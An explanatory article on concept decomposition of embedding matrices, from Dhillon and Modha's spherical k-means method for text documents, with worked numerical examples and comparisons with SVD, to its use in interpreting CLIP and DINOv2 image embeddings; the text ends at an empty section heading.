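# Concept decomposition of embedding matrices

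## What an embedding matrix is and why researchers decompose it

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a machine-learning model uses to represent an input such as an image or a document. An embedding matrix is a table of these vectors. Concept decomposition is a family of methods that express every embedding in the table as a weighted sum of vectors from a shared set, called "concept vectors". Inderjit Dhillon and Dharmendra Modha introduced the technique for text documents in 1999. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained models compute internally, now apply it and closely related methods to image models, hoping that the concept vectors will match things a person would recognise, such as dogs, grass or stripes.

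Researchers also have a practical reason to decompose embeddings. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (Li, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who has a photograph of a dog and wants to find more pictures of dogs. A search for the most similar embeddings may rank an image without a dog highly because the overall scene is similar. If the embedding were split into an animal part and a scene part, the search could use only the animal part.

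### From an image to a vector

Many current image models are vision transformers, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) tested at large scale. The model first cuts the image into square patches. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide gives HW/P² patches that are P pixels on a side, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Each of those patches consists of 768 raw numbers (16 × 16 pixels, three colour values each). The model multiplies each patch's numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed size, then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. It also places one extra vector at the front of the sequence, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. A stack of layers updates all the vectors, mixing information between them, and the class token's final vector represents the whole image.

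A researcher can therefore fill the table with one embedding per image or one per patch. The embedding for an image is the class token or, if the model has none, the average of the patch vectors. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) used patches, and one of its data sets has 5,794 bird photographs. Those photographs make a table of 5,794 rows with one embedding per image, or about 1.5 million rows with one per 14-pixel patch. Per-patch embeddings can show where in a picture a concept appears, but only roughly, because the layers have already mixed information from the rest of the image into every patch.

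Two models appear often in this research. One is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, so that an image and its own caption get similar embeddings and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. Images and text therefore share one space, which has 512 or 768 dimensions in the vision-transformer versions, and researchers can compare an image's embedding directly with that of a word or sentence.

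*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model of the same name, trained on 142 million images without any text. During training, one copy of a network learned to match another copy's output on different crops of the same image and on patches hidden from the first copy. The model's embeddings have between 384 and 1,536 numbers, depending on its size, and it has no text encoder. Meta has since released a much larger successor, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), but Chiaburu and colleagues were still using DINOv2 in 2026.

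### Length, angle and clusters

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but the geometry is the same with two. Suppose a model gave four photographs these embeddings:

| Photograph | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Empty beach | (5, 0) |
| Beach with a dog in the distance | (4, 3) |
| Dog close up, sea behind it | (3, 4) |
| Dog in a studio | (0, 5) |

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. All four vectors have length 5. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. It is (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96 for the two mixed photographs, and 0 for the empty beach and the studio dog, whose vectors are at right angles. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Length has no effect, so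 (8, 6) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 even though the two points are 5 units apart. CLIP's training objective uses cosine similarity to score image–caption pairs, and Oquab and colleagues used it to find near-duplicate images.

Ordinary k-means sorts vectors into k groups by distance. It starts from k provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, replaces each centre with the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. With k = 2 and the empty beach and the studio dog as starting centres, the distant-dog photograph joins the beach and the close-up joins the studio dog. The new centres are (4.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 4.5). Another round changes nothing, so the procedure stops. On larger data sets, different starting centres can produce different clusters. The method scales well. To assemble DINOv2's training data, Oquab and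 colleagues sorted a huge pool of web images into 100,000 clusters, expecting each to capture a different type of content. Dhillon and Modha's algorithm uses a variant, spherical k-means, which compares vectors by cosine similarity and rescales every centre to length 1.

In the example, clustering treats the photograph of a beach with a distant dog only as a beach photograph, which leaves out the information that it also shows a dog.

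### The embedding matrix as a product

Some notation makes the alternative precise. Stack n embeddings of d numbers each as the rows of a table, and the result is the embedding matrix A, with n rows and d columns. Stack k concept vectors in the same way and the result is the dictionary C, with k rows and d columns. The coefficients Z form a third table, with one row per embedding and one column per concept vector. A decomposition is the approximation

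A ≈ ZC

and for a single image with embedding a and coefficients z₁ to zₖ it reads

a ≈ z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + … + zₖcₖ.

A weighted sum of the concept vectors approximates the image's embedding. Researchers usually measure the remaining difference by the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between A and ZC over all entries.

The two cluster centres from the example, "beach" and "dog", can serve as the concept vectors. K-means gives the distant-dog photograph the coefficients (1, 0), which rebuilds its embedding (4, 3) as (4.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 2.5. If the coefficients can take any value, 0.75 of "beach" plus about 0.42 of "dog" gives (4, 3) exactly, and the photograph's row of Z shows that it contains some of each.

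A perfect fit does not determine the concept vectors. In two dimensions, any two vectors that do not lie on one line would rebuild all four photographs without error, including pairs that correspond to nothing a person would name. Full-size matrices also allow many equally good dictionaries. For any invertible k-by-k matrix R, (ZR⁻¹)(RC) equals ZC, so a different dictionary with adjusted coefficients achieves the same error. In practice, researchers use constraints to select the concept vectors. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), most unsupervised methods for extracting concepts fit this template and "only differ in their constraints".

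Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) had already compared several decomposition methods in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. K-means represents each embedding with a single concept vector. Principal component analysis, which uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), requires concept vectors to be at right angles to one another. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires that Z and C contain no negative numbers. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to reconstruct each embedding from a few concept vectors in a large dictionary.

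### Why not read the coordinates directly

Without decomposition, searching the columns of A for one that represents "dog" usually fails because individual neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) cites neurons that respond both to cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One explanation is that the network encodes a feature in the joint state of many neurons, so each neuron means little alone. A related idea, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If so, as Chiaburu and colleagues point out, individual neurons are the wrong place to look for concepts.

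A further reason applies to CLIP's final embeddings, because the training objective depends only on cosine similarities between images and captions. Applying the same rotation to all image and caption embeddings preserves these similarities but changes the individual coordinates. The objective therefore doesn't favor aligning "dog" with a single coordinate, such as 212, over a direction that combines all 512.

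Decomposition methods look for concepts along directions that are slanted relative to the coordinate axes. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that each concept corresponds to a direction in embedding space and that when an image contains several concepts, their contributions add. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes the first claim as an observation about what networks learn, but it is safer to treat both claims as assumptions. Chiaburu and colleagues list the structural properties that sparse-autoencoder research usually aims for (many more concept vectors than dimensions, nearly at right angles, with only a few active for any input) and argue that a dictionary could have all of them without matching a single human concept. They also cite work on concepts that interact, or that fill subspaces of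 differing dimension instead of a line.

Li and colleagues still treat an embedding as a sum of concept components, but they do not require each concept to be a single direction. They represent each concept as a cone, the set of all non-negative combinations of several vectors, so two different dogs can have different "animal" components. The choice between a direction and a cone matters because the algorithms do not check the assumption, and one set to find 50 concept vectors will return 50 whether or not the model organises images that way.

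### Putting names to concept vectors

The vectors that a decomposition produces have no labels. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field, Schwalbe (2022) defines a semantic concept as a notion that natural language can describe, and distinguishes two ways to find vectors for concepts. Supervised methods start from labelled examples of a concept, such as stripes, and look for a matching vector. Unsupervised methods, which include most decompositions, find the vectors first, and someone must then work out what they represent.

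There are two usual ways of doing that, and *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses both. The first is to take the images with the largest coefficients in a concept's column of Z and look for what they have in common. This works for any image model, but it shows only the extremes. A vector whose top ten images are all beaches may also have moderate coefficients on deserts and car parks.

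The second way is to embed a pool of text descriptions and pick the ones that score highest along the concept vector. This needs no human judgement, but it requires text and images to be in the same space, so it suits CLIP and does not work on DINOv2 embeddings as they stand. The result also depends on the pool, and the procedure returns the best available match even when nothing fits well. Zhao and colleagues used an existing set of descriptions of the classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

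### Rebuilding, recognising and using

A finished decomposition can be judged by whether ZC reconstructs A, whether people recognise the concepts, and whether the model uses them. These questions are easy to confuse, and a good result on one is only weak evidence about the others.

Rebuilding is the easiest to measure but, as the two-dimensional example showed, the least informative about meaning. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) approximates CLIP embeddings as sums of word embeddings, and states that its coefficients, which are fitted after the fact, "are not activations measured inside CLIP". Quite different sets of words can also give similar reconstructions, because many words have similar embeddings.

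Researchers need a separate test of whether people recognise the concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders in 27 combinations of autoencoder type, image model and data set. For each concept they tested, a language model wrote an explanation based on captions of image patches and the concept's coefficients for those patches, then used the explanation to predict the coefficients on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and true values, so a concept that someone can put into words should score near 1. The autoencoders explained between 89% and 99% of the variance in the embeddings, but their average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

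Those low scores may partly reflect the captioning rather than the concepts, because captions discard visual detail. The human check was also small. Sixteen people judged two concepts, and across 14 images their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Even so, the gap between rebuilding and recognition is wide. Measures of recognisability also disagree with each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes scoring a concept by how alike its strongly activating images are, but Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between that score and theirs.

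Whether the model uses a concept is a causal question. Fel and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn. The concept "grass" may be easy to recognise and needed to rebuild the embedding, but the classifier may not use it to label the dog. To test this, they set the coefficients to zero one concept at a time, starting with those rated most important, feed the rebuilt embedding through the network's remaining layers, and record how the output changes. A large drop is evidence that the concept mattered. However, an embedding with a concept removed may not resemble anything the network would produce from a real image.

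Papers sometimes fail to separate these last two questions. *SCoCCA* (2026) defines "purity" as alignment with meanings that people understand, but measures it by removing and swapping concepts and checking the performance of a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the embeddings. This tests what the probe relies on, and no person judges the concepts. Use is even harder to define for the final embeddings of CLIP and DINOv2, because no layers of the image encoder come after them. For CLIP, "use" has to mean an effect on how images match captions. For DINOv2, it usually means an effect on a classifier that a researcher has added, and a result about that classifier may not hold for another one trained on the same embeddings.

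## The original algorithm: concept decomposition of text documents

Dhillon and Modha developed concept decomposition at IBM as a way to compress and search large collections of text. They introduced it in a research report, *Concept Decompositions for Large Sparse Text Data using Clustering* (Dhillon and Modha, 1999), which the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2001. Their patent, *Concept decomposition using clustering*, filed in 2000 and granted in 2003, describes the procedure step by step.

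The method first uses spherical k-means to sort the documents into k clusters and turns the average of each cluster into a concept vector. It then uses a least-squares fit to approximate every document as a weighted sum of all k concept vectors.

The rows of A hold word counts here, whereas for an image model they would hold the outputs of a trained network. Word counts make the results much easier to interpret because each column stands for a known word. Listing the words with the largest entries in a concept vector shows what it is about.

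### From documents to unit vectors

In the patent's version, the program first ignores capital letters and drops words such as "the" and "and", which carry little content. It may also reduce words to their stems, so that "wing" and "wings" count as one word. It then counts how often each remaining word occurs in each document. These counts form a table with one row per document and one column per word (the patent puts documents in the columns, but the method is the same). A document usually contains at most 1% to 5% of the collection's words, so nearly all the entries are zero.

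Finally, the program divides each row by its length. Without this step, long documents would have too much influence because their counts are larger. *Spherical k-Means Clustering* (Hornik, Feinerer and colleagues, 2012) gives this reason for comparing documents by angle instead of distance. After the division, all documents lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the cosine similarity of two documents is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

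Five tiny documents with a three-word vocabulary are enough to follow the whole algorithm:

| Document | "patient" | "effect" | "wing" | Unit vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Medical 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Aero 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Aero 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Mixed | 3 | 0 | 4 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

Some words indicate a document's subject better than others. In *Feature Selection and Document Clustering*, Dhillon, Kogan and Nicholas counted words in a collection of abstracts from medicine, information science and aerodynamics. "Patient" occurs in 301 medical abstracts and no aerodynamics abstracts, "wing" in one medical abstract and 216 aerodynamics abstracts, and "effect" in hundreds of each.

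### Clustering by direction

Spherical k-means needs a starting point, either k provisional centres or a provisional division of the documents into k groups. It then repeats three operations:

1. Assign each document to the centre with which it has the highest cosine similarity.
2. For each cluster j, compute the average mⱼ of its documents and rescale it to length 1, which gives the new centre cⱼ = mⱼ / ‖mⱼ‖.
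3. Compute the quality Q, the sum over all documents of the cosine between the document and its own centre. Stop if Q has risen by less than a chosen threshold.

The final centres are the concept vectors. The rescaling is necessary because the average of unit vectors that point in different directions has length less than 1.

In this example, k = 2 and the starting centres are Medical 1 and Aero 1. Medical 2 has a cosine of 0.8 with Medical 1 and 0 with Aero 1, so it joins the medical cluster. Aero 2 joins the aerodynamics cluster. The mixed document has a cosine of 0.6 with Medical 1 and 0.8 with Aero 1, so it also joins the aerodynamics cluster. With these starting centres, Q is 1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 4.4.

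The average of the medical cluster is (0.9, 0.3, 0), which has length 0.949. The average of the aerodynamics cluster is (0.2, 0.2, 0.867), with length 0.912. Dividing by these lengths gives the concept vectors

c₁ = (0.949, 0.316, 0) and c₂ = (0.219, 0.219, 0.951).

The first is mostly "patient", with some "effect". The second is mostly "wing", with a little of the other two words. Q rises to 4.632. Every document is still closest to its own centre, so another round changes nothing and the algorithm stops.

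The steps take little computation and memory on text. To compute a cosine, the program only has to multiply the entries for words that occur in both vectors, and it doesn't need to store the zeros.

### Why Q never falls, and how the algorithm gets stuck

Neither of the first two operations can lower Q. Reassignment moves a document only to a centre with which it has a higher cosine, so each term in the sum stays the same or grows. To see why recomputing the centres cannot lower Q either, let sⱼ be the sum of the document vectors in cluster j. The cosines between these documents and any unit vector c add up to the dot product of sⱼ and c. As Hornik and colleagues show, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that this product is at most ‖sⱼ‖, with equality exactly when c points in the same direction as sⱼ. The rescaled average points in that direction, so no other unit vector gives the cluster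 a higher sum of cosines.

Q also cannot exceed the number of documents, because no cosine is greater than 1. Since Q never falls and has an upper bound, it must converge to some value, but Hornik and colleagues point out that this value is not guaranteed to be the highest possible.

The algorithm can fail even on these five documents. Suppose it starts from a random division that puts Medical 1, Aero 1 and Mixed in one group and the two documents containing "effect" in the other. The centres of these groups are (0.664, 0, 0.747) and (0.485, 0.728, 0.485). Each document has a higher cosine with its own centre than with the other one. Medical 1, for example, has a cosine of 0.664 with its own centre and 0.485 with the other. The algorithm therefore stops at once, with Q = 4.058. The division by subject has Q = 4.632, the highest of the 15 ways to split five documents into two groups. The second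 "concept" the algorithm finds is the word "effect", which occurs in one document on each subject.

The algorithm misses the better solution because it evaluates each move as if the centres were fixed, although moving a document shifts the centres of both the cluster it leaves and the cluster it joins. Ordinary k-means has the same weakness, which Dhillon and colleagues demonstrate with three points on a line, at 0, 2/3 and 1. If the first two start in one cluster, its centre is 1/3, and the middle point is equally far from both centres. K-means therefore doesn't move it, and the squared error remains 2/9. Moving it to the other cluster would reduce the error to 1/18.

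Hornik and colleagues describe a remedy that Dhillon, Guan and Kogan proposed in 2002. When the ordinary procedure stops, the program computes how Q would change if a single document moved, including the effect of the shift in both centres. It makes the best such move and then resumes the ordinary procedure. In the example, moving Medical 1 to the "effect" group raises Q from 4.058 to 4.204. Aero 2 is then closer to the other centre, and the next ordinary round produces the division by subject. Such moves, or chains of them, let the algorithm escape some poor solutions but do not guarantee the best one.

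A simpler precaution is to choose the starting point carefully. The patent reports satisfactory results from assigning documents to clusters at random, and suggests trying several random divisions and starting from the one with the highest Q. It also suggests computing a single concept vector for the whole collection and starting from k slightly altered copies of it.

The user must also choose k. According to the patent, the number is arbitrary and is expected to depend on the available computing power and how finely the user wants to divide the collection. Dhillon and Modha found that the clusters in their text data had a "fractal-like" and "self-similar" structure. If a collection looks much the same at every level of detail, the data do not determine a correct value of k, and a list of 50 concepts summarizes the collection at only one of those levels.

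### From one concept to a mixture

The clusters alone give a decomposition of the form A ≈ ZC, where each row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For unit vectors, the squared distance between a document and its centre is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the total squared error for n documents is 2n − 2Q. Maximising Q is therefore equivalent to minimising the reconstruction error under this strict constraint on Z. In the example, the error is 10 − 9.265 = 0.735.

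A slightly looser rule lets each document use a scaled copy of its concept vector. The best scale is the cosine between the two, and the error falls to 0.704. The documentation for *SphericalKMeans*, a clustering routine in the open-source multimedia library OpenIMAJ, states the problem in this form, with unit-length centres and at most one non-zero coefficient per item. Free scaling changes the objective slightly, because the best centres then maximise the sum of the squared cosines instead of the sum of the cosines.

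Under both rules the mixed document counts as an aerodynamics document and nothing else, although 3 of its 7 words are "patient". The second stage of concept decomposition removes this limitation. It keeps the concept vectors, discards the cluster assignments and lets every document use all k concept vectors with whatever coefficients give the smallest squared error. The formula is

Z = ACᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹

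where Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns exchanged.

The weighted sums of the concept vectors form a flat subspace, which is a plane when k = 2. The shortest line from a document to this subspace meets it at right angles, so the error of the closest approximation is at right angles to every concept vector. For a document a with coefficients z, this means (a − zC)Cᵀ = 0. Rearranging gives z(CCᵀ) = aCᵀ, and multiplying by the inverse of CCᵀ gives the formula for the coefficients. The inverse exists as long as no concept vector is a weighted sum of the others.

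Both parts have a plain meaning. ACᵀ contains the cosine of every document with every concept vector. CCᵀ contains the cosines of the concept vectors with one another, and its inverse corrects for their overlap. If the concept vectors were all at right angles, CCᵀ would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the coefficients would simply be the cosines. In the example c₁ and c₂ have a cosine of 0.277, so the correction matters:

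| Document | Cosine with c₁ | Cosine with c₂ | Coefficient of c₁ | Coefficient of c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical 1 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.96 | −0.05 |
| Medical 2 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Aero 1 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.29 | 1.03 |
| Aero 2 | 0.19 | 0.89 | −0.06 | 0.91 |
| Mixed | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The mixed document is now about 0.35 of the medical concept plus 0.80 of the aerodynamics concept, so its row of Z records both subjects. The total squared error falls from 0.704 to 0.509.

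The negative coefficients are harder to interpret. Aero 1 contains only the word "wing", and its cosine with the medical concept c₁ is 0, yet its coefficient for c₁ is −0.29. This happens because c₂ contains some "patient" from the mixed document in its cluster. To rebuild Aero 1 without that word, the fit uses slightly more than one unit of c₂ and subtracts some of c₁ to cancel "patient". The negative coefficient is therefore a correction to c₂ and does not mean that the document is "anti-medical". Because of such corrections, the coefficients can be negative, need not add up to 1, and depend on which other concept vectors are in the dictionary, so they are not proportions.

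The fit can also give a document a nonzero entry for a word it never contained. The rebuilt mixed document is (0.51, 0.28, 0.76), with a substantial entry for "effect" because both concept vectors include that word. This entry accounts for most of the document's remaining error, but it can be useful in a search engine, since a query for "effect" might reasonably find documents on subjects where the word is common.

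Searching depends only on the subspace that the concept vectors span, so other vectors that span it can replace them. According to its page at UT Austin, the Texas group's program for the method, *spkmeans*, can reduce a table of documents by concept decomposition or by a QR decomposition of the concept vectors, which replaces them with perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace. The approximation is identical, and it is simpler to compute because there is no overlap between vectors to correct for. However, the perpendicular vectors no longer correspond to clusters, so the original concept vectors are still needed to read the coefficients as amounts of a concept.

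### How it compares with the singular value decomposition

When Dhillon and Modha wrote their report, the method to beat was latent semantic analysis, which applies the singular value decomposition (SVD) to the table of word counts. The SVD writes any matrix as

A = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are the right singular vectors, which are unit vectors perpendicular to one another. The first accounts for the largest possible share of the rows' total squared length. Each later one accounts for as much of the remainder as possible while staying perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Σ holds the singular values, whose squares measure how much of the squared length each direction accounts for. The rows of UΣ give the documents' coefficients.

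Keeping only the first k directions gives the truncated SVD. As *Deterministic Feature Selection for k-means Clustering* (2011) states, no other matrix of rank k or less comes closer to A in squared error. Concept decomposition lacks this guarantee. (A matrix has rank k or less if all its rows are weighted sums of k vectors.) The squared error of the truncated SVD is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. In the example, the squared singular values are 2.85, 1.65 and 0.50, which add up to 5, the total squared length of five unit vectors. Keeping the first two leaves an error of 0.501.

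Concept decomposition also produces a matrix of rank at most k, so it can equal the SVD but never beat it for the same k. The four approximations of the example, all with two vectors in the dictionary, compare as follows:

| Approximation | Squared error | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One concept vector per document, coefficient fixed at 1 | 0.735 | 14.7% |
| One concept vector per document, freely scaled | 0.704 | 14.1% |
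| Concept decomposition (least squares on both vectors) | 0.509 | 10.2% |
| Truncated SVD | 0.501 | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from representing each document as a mix of concepts. With mixing allowed, the cluster averages do almost as well as the best possible pair of vectors.

The pairs look quite different. The first two singular vectors are (0.591, 0.301, 0.748) and (0.769, 0.069, −0.635). The first blends all three words, and every document has a large positive coefficient on it. The second is a contrast, positive for "patient" and negative for "wing". The mixed document has coefficients of 0.95 and −0.05 on these vectors, so it is typical of the collection and leans slightly towards aerodynamics. This description is accurate, but neither vector represents medicine or aerodynamics on its own, so a reader has to combine the two to recover the subjects.

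The same pattern occurs in other collections of documents. Word counts are never negative, so the first singular vector, the direction that best accounts for all of them, usually has a positive entry for every word. The later singular vectors are at right angles to it, so they must have both positive and negative entries, which makes them contrasts. Concept vectors have no negative entries because they are averages of word counts, and they need not be at right angles to each other.

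Latent semantic analysis helps search by measuring associations between documents that have no words in common. *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis* (2013) explains that this is possible because documents have mostly zero entries before the reduction but typically not after it. Medical 1 and Aero 2 share no words, so their cosine is 0. After the truncated SVD it is about 0.12, because "effect" links the two subjects. Concept decomposition preserves this benefit, with a cosine of about 0.16.

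Clustering is also closely connected to the SVD mathematically. *Dimensionality Reduction for k-Means Clustering and Low Rank Approximation* (2014) treats ordinary k-means as a low-rank approximation with the extra constraint that each row of the approximation must equal one of k centres. It shows that to find a clustering whose squared error is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best, it is enough to cluster the data after projecting them onto the first k/ε singular vectors, rounded up. With 10 clusters and a tolerance of 10%, that means 100 singular vectors. This number does not depend on the size of the vocabulary, and in general it cannot be reduced. The leading singular vectors therefore preserve most of the information needed for k-means, even though none of them has to resemble a cluster centre.

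### Results on real collections

Dhillon and Modha's best-known test checks the clustering stage on its own. They merged three collections of abstracts, from medicine, information science and aerodynamics, into a set of 3,893 documents, and asked spherical k-means for three clusters. The merged set contained 24,574 different words after the removal of stopwords, and they kept 4,099 of these by leaving out very rare and very frequent ones. Dhillon, Kogan and Nicholas reproduce the outcome:

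| | Medicine | Information science | Aerodynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 1,004 | 5 | 4 |
| Cluster 2 | 18 | 1,440 | 16 |
| Cluster 3 | 11 | 15 | 1,380 |

The algorithm put only 69 documents, fewer than 2%, in the wrong cluster, although it had no access to the subject labels. The test was favourable, however. *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions* (Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues, 2005) describes the same collection as easy to cluster, because its three sources are well separated and of similar size. The experimenters also knew that three was the right number of clusters.

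The choice of words can matter as much as the algorithm. Dhillon and colleagues later removed two empty documents and selected words by how much their frequency varies across the collection, again without using the labels. They clustered the documents with a different procedure, which first splits the collection along its directions of greatest variation and then refines the result with k-means. It also misplaced 69 documents with 600 words, but 53 with 1,300 words and 989 with 500. A second way of scoring words led to only 94 errors with 500 words, so the 989 errors had more to do with which words remained and where the refinement started than with vocabulary size.

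Dhillon and Modha's central result for the full decomposition is that its reconstruction errors were close to those of the truncated SVD. They observed this on collections of several thousand short texts each, including abstracts of grants from the US National Science Foundation. No theorem guarantees it, and cluster centres can in principle span a subspace that approximates the documents poorly.

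They also found that the concept vectors were sparse, with most entries equal to zero, and localised, meaning that each concentrated its weight on a limited set of words, while the singular vectors were dense and spread over the whole vocabulary. The concept vectors also tended towards being perpendicular to one another, as one would expect of clusters that share few words. Nearly perpendicular concept vectors make the coefficients easier to interpret. CCᵀ is then close to the identity matrix, so a concept's coefficient is close to its cosine with the document, and corrections for overlap, like the −0.29 in the example, are smaller.

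Despite these differences, the two sets of vectors spanned nearly the same subspace. Dhillon and Modha called this "surprising" and used principal angles to measure how close the subspaces were. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, up to k angles. If all of them are zero, the subspaces are identical. In the five-document example, the plane of the two concept vectors and the plane of the two singular vectors share a line, so the first angle is 0. The second is about 5 degrees.

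The reconstruction error therefore gives hardly any reason to prefer one dictionary over the other, and the case for concept vectors rests on people being able to read them. It also follows that the singular vectors contain most of the information in the concept vectors, in a less convenient form, so one later method for image embeddings rotates the singular vectors instead of clustering.

The patent also argues for concept decomposition on the grounds of memory use. On an IBM RS/6000 computer with 256 megabytes of memory, the SVD ran out of memory after 235 singular vectors, while concept decomposition handled more than 500 concept vectors, probably because sparse vectors take up less space than dense ones. With over twice as many vectors, concept decomposition eventually reached a lower error. This is consistent with the optimality of the SVD, which holds only for equal k. The comparison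 is a weak reason to choose the method today, since computers have far more memory and, as *Dimensionality Reduction for k-Means Clustering and Low Rank Approximation* notes, randomised algorithms can now approximate the SVD with only a few passes over the data.

The decomposition also saves less storage than the reduction in columns suggests, because most word counts are zero and most coefficients usually are not. The patent gives the example of 100,000 documents with 100,000 different words, which 1,000 concept vectors reduce to a table of 100,000 by 1,000, with a hundredth of the columns. At the patent's figure of 1% to 5% non-zero entries, a document has between 1,000 and 5,000 non-zero word counts before the fit and usually 1,000 non-zero coefficients after it. With a vocabulary of 4,099 words, a document that uses 1% of them has about 41 non-zero counts, so 500 coefficients would take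 up more space than the original row.

Results are weaker where the documents do not form clear groups. In *Text Mining II*, a university lecture on applied linear algebra, Saito (2025) fits papers from the machine-learning conference NIPS using 50 ordinary k-means centres and least squares. The length of the error was 0.7227 times that of the data matrix, so the fit left 52% of the total squared length unexplained. The first 100 singular vectors gave a relative error of 0.6074, leaving 37% unexplained. The SVD had the advantage of twice as many vectors, so these figures do not show how the methods would compare at equal k.

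Saito also searched for the words "entropy", "minimum" and "maximum", counting a paper as a match if the cosine was at least 0.1. The search returned 15 papers with the original vectors, 4 with the 100 singular vectors, and none with the 50 centres. Saito concludes that the approach should work well if a collection consists of k different topics, but may not be worth the computation for the NIPS papers, which have little cluster structure. Machine-learning papers share much of their vocabulary, so their cluster averages are likely to resemble one another more than the averages of medical and aerodynamics abstracts do.

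### Clusters as probability distributions

Dhillon and Modha justified cosine similarity mainly by how well it works on text. Banerjee and colleagues later justified it statistically by describing a random process for which spherical k-means is a natural estimation method.

The process uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays the role for directions that the bell curve plays for ordinary numbers. It assigns to a unit vector x the probability density

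f(x) = b(κ) · exp(κ μ·x)

where μ is a unit vector called the mean direction, μ·x is the cosine between μ and x, and b(κ) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. The density is highest at μ and falls off equally in all directions around it. The concentration κ controls how fast. With κ = 0 every direction is equally likely, and as κ grows the distribution shrinks towards the single point μ.

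Given a set of unit vectors from one such distribution, the most likely value of μ is their sum divided by the length of the sum, which is also the formula for a concept vector. Rescaling the average to length 1 therefore gives the most likely direction around which the documents scatter.

Modelling a collection with several subjects requires a mixture of k such distributions. The model generates each document by picking one of the k distributions at random, with probabilities α₁ to αₖ, and drawing a direction from it. Since we can't observe which distribution produced each document, Banerjee and colleagues estimate the parameters with expectation maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first step computes the probability that each distribution produced each document. The second uses these probabilities as weights to update μ, κ and α for each distribution.

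Spherical k-means is the special case in which all the α are equal, all the κ are equal, and each document goes entirely to its most probable cluster. With equal α and κ, a document's most probable cluster is the one whose mean direction has the highest cosine with it, whatever the value of κ. The version with probabilities also becomes spherical k-means as the common κ grows without limit. For the mixed document, whose cosines with the two centres are 0.57 and 0.89, the probability of belonging to the aerodynamics cluster is 0.58 when κ = 1 and 0.96 when κ = 10, and it approaches 1 as κ increases further.

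This derivation makes the hidden assumptions of the algorithm visible. It treats all clusters as equally common and equally tight, which real subjects seldom are. Banerjee and colleagues estimate a separate concentration for each cluster from the average cosine r between its documents and its centre, using the approximation

κ ≈ (rd − r³) / (1 − r²)

where d is the number of dimensions. The centres of the five-document example have r = 0.949 and r = 0.912, which gives concentrations of about 20 for the medical cluster and 12 for the looser aerodynamics cluster. In their experiments on text and gene-expression data, separate concentrations led to better clusters than spherical k-means, especially when the clusters overlapped or differed greatly in size.

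The probabilistic interpretation applies only to the clustering stage. The mixture model assumes that each document comes from a single distribution, so a probability of 0.58 expresses uncertainty about which one. The least-squares coefficients of 0.35 and 0.80 instead measure how much of each concept vector the document contains. A document that is half about medicine and half about wings could have clear coefficients for both concepts even though the distribution it came from is uncertain, because the mixture model cannot represent a document with two subjects.

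## Cluster averages as concept vectors for images

Dhillon and Modha's algorithm runs on any table of numbers, including a table of image embeddings, but the resulting cluster averages are harder to interpret. A document cluster's average is a weighted list of words, whereas the average of a cluster of CLIP or DINOv2 embeddings is a dense vector of hundreds of positive and negative numbers that don't correspond to words, so someone has to name it by looking at the images closest to it.

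Convolutional networks, which predate vision transformers, are an intermediate case. Many of their layers end with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so cluster averages have no negative entries either. But each coordinate is still a neuron, and many neurons are polysemantic.

### The direction that all the images share

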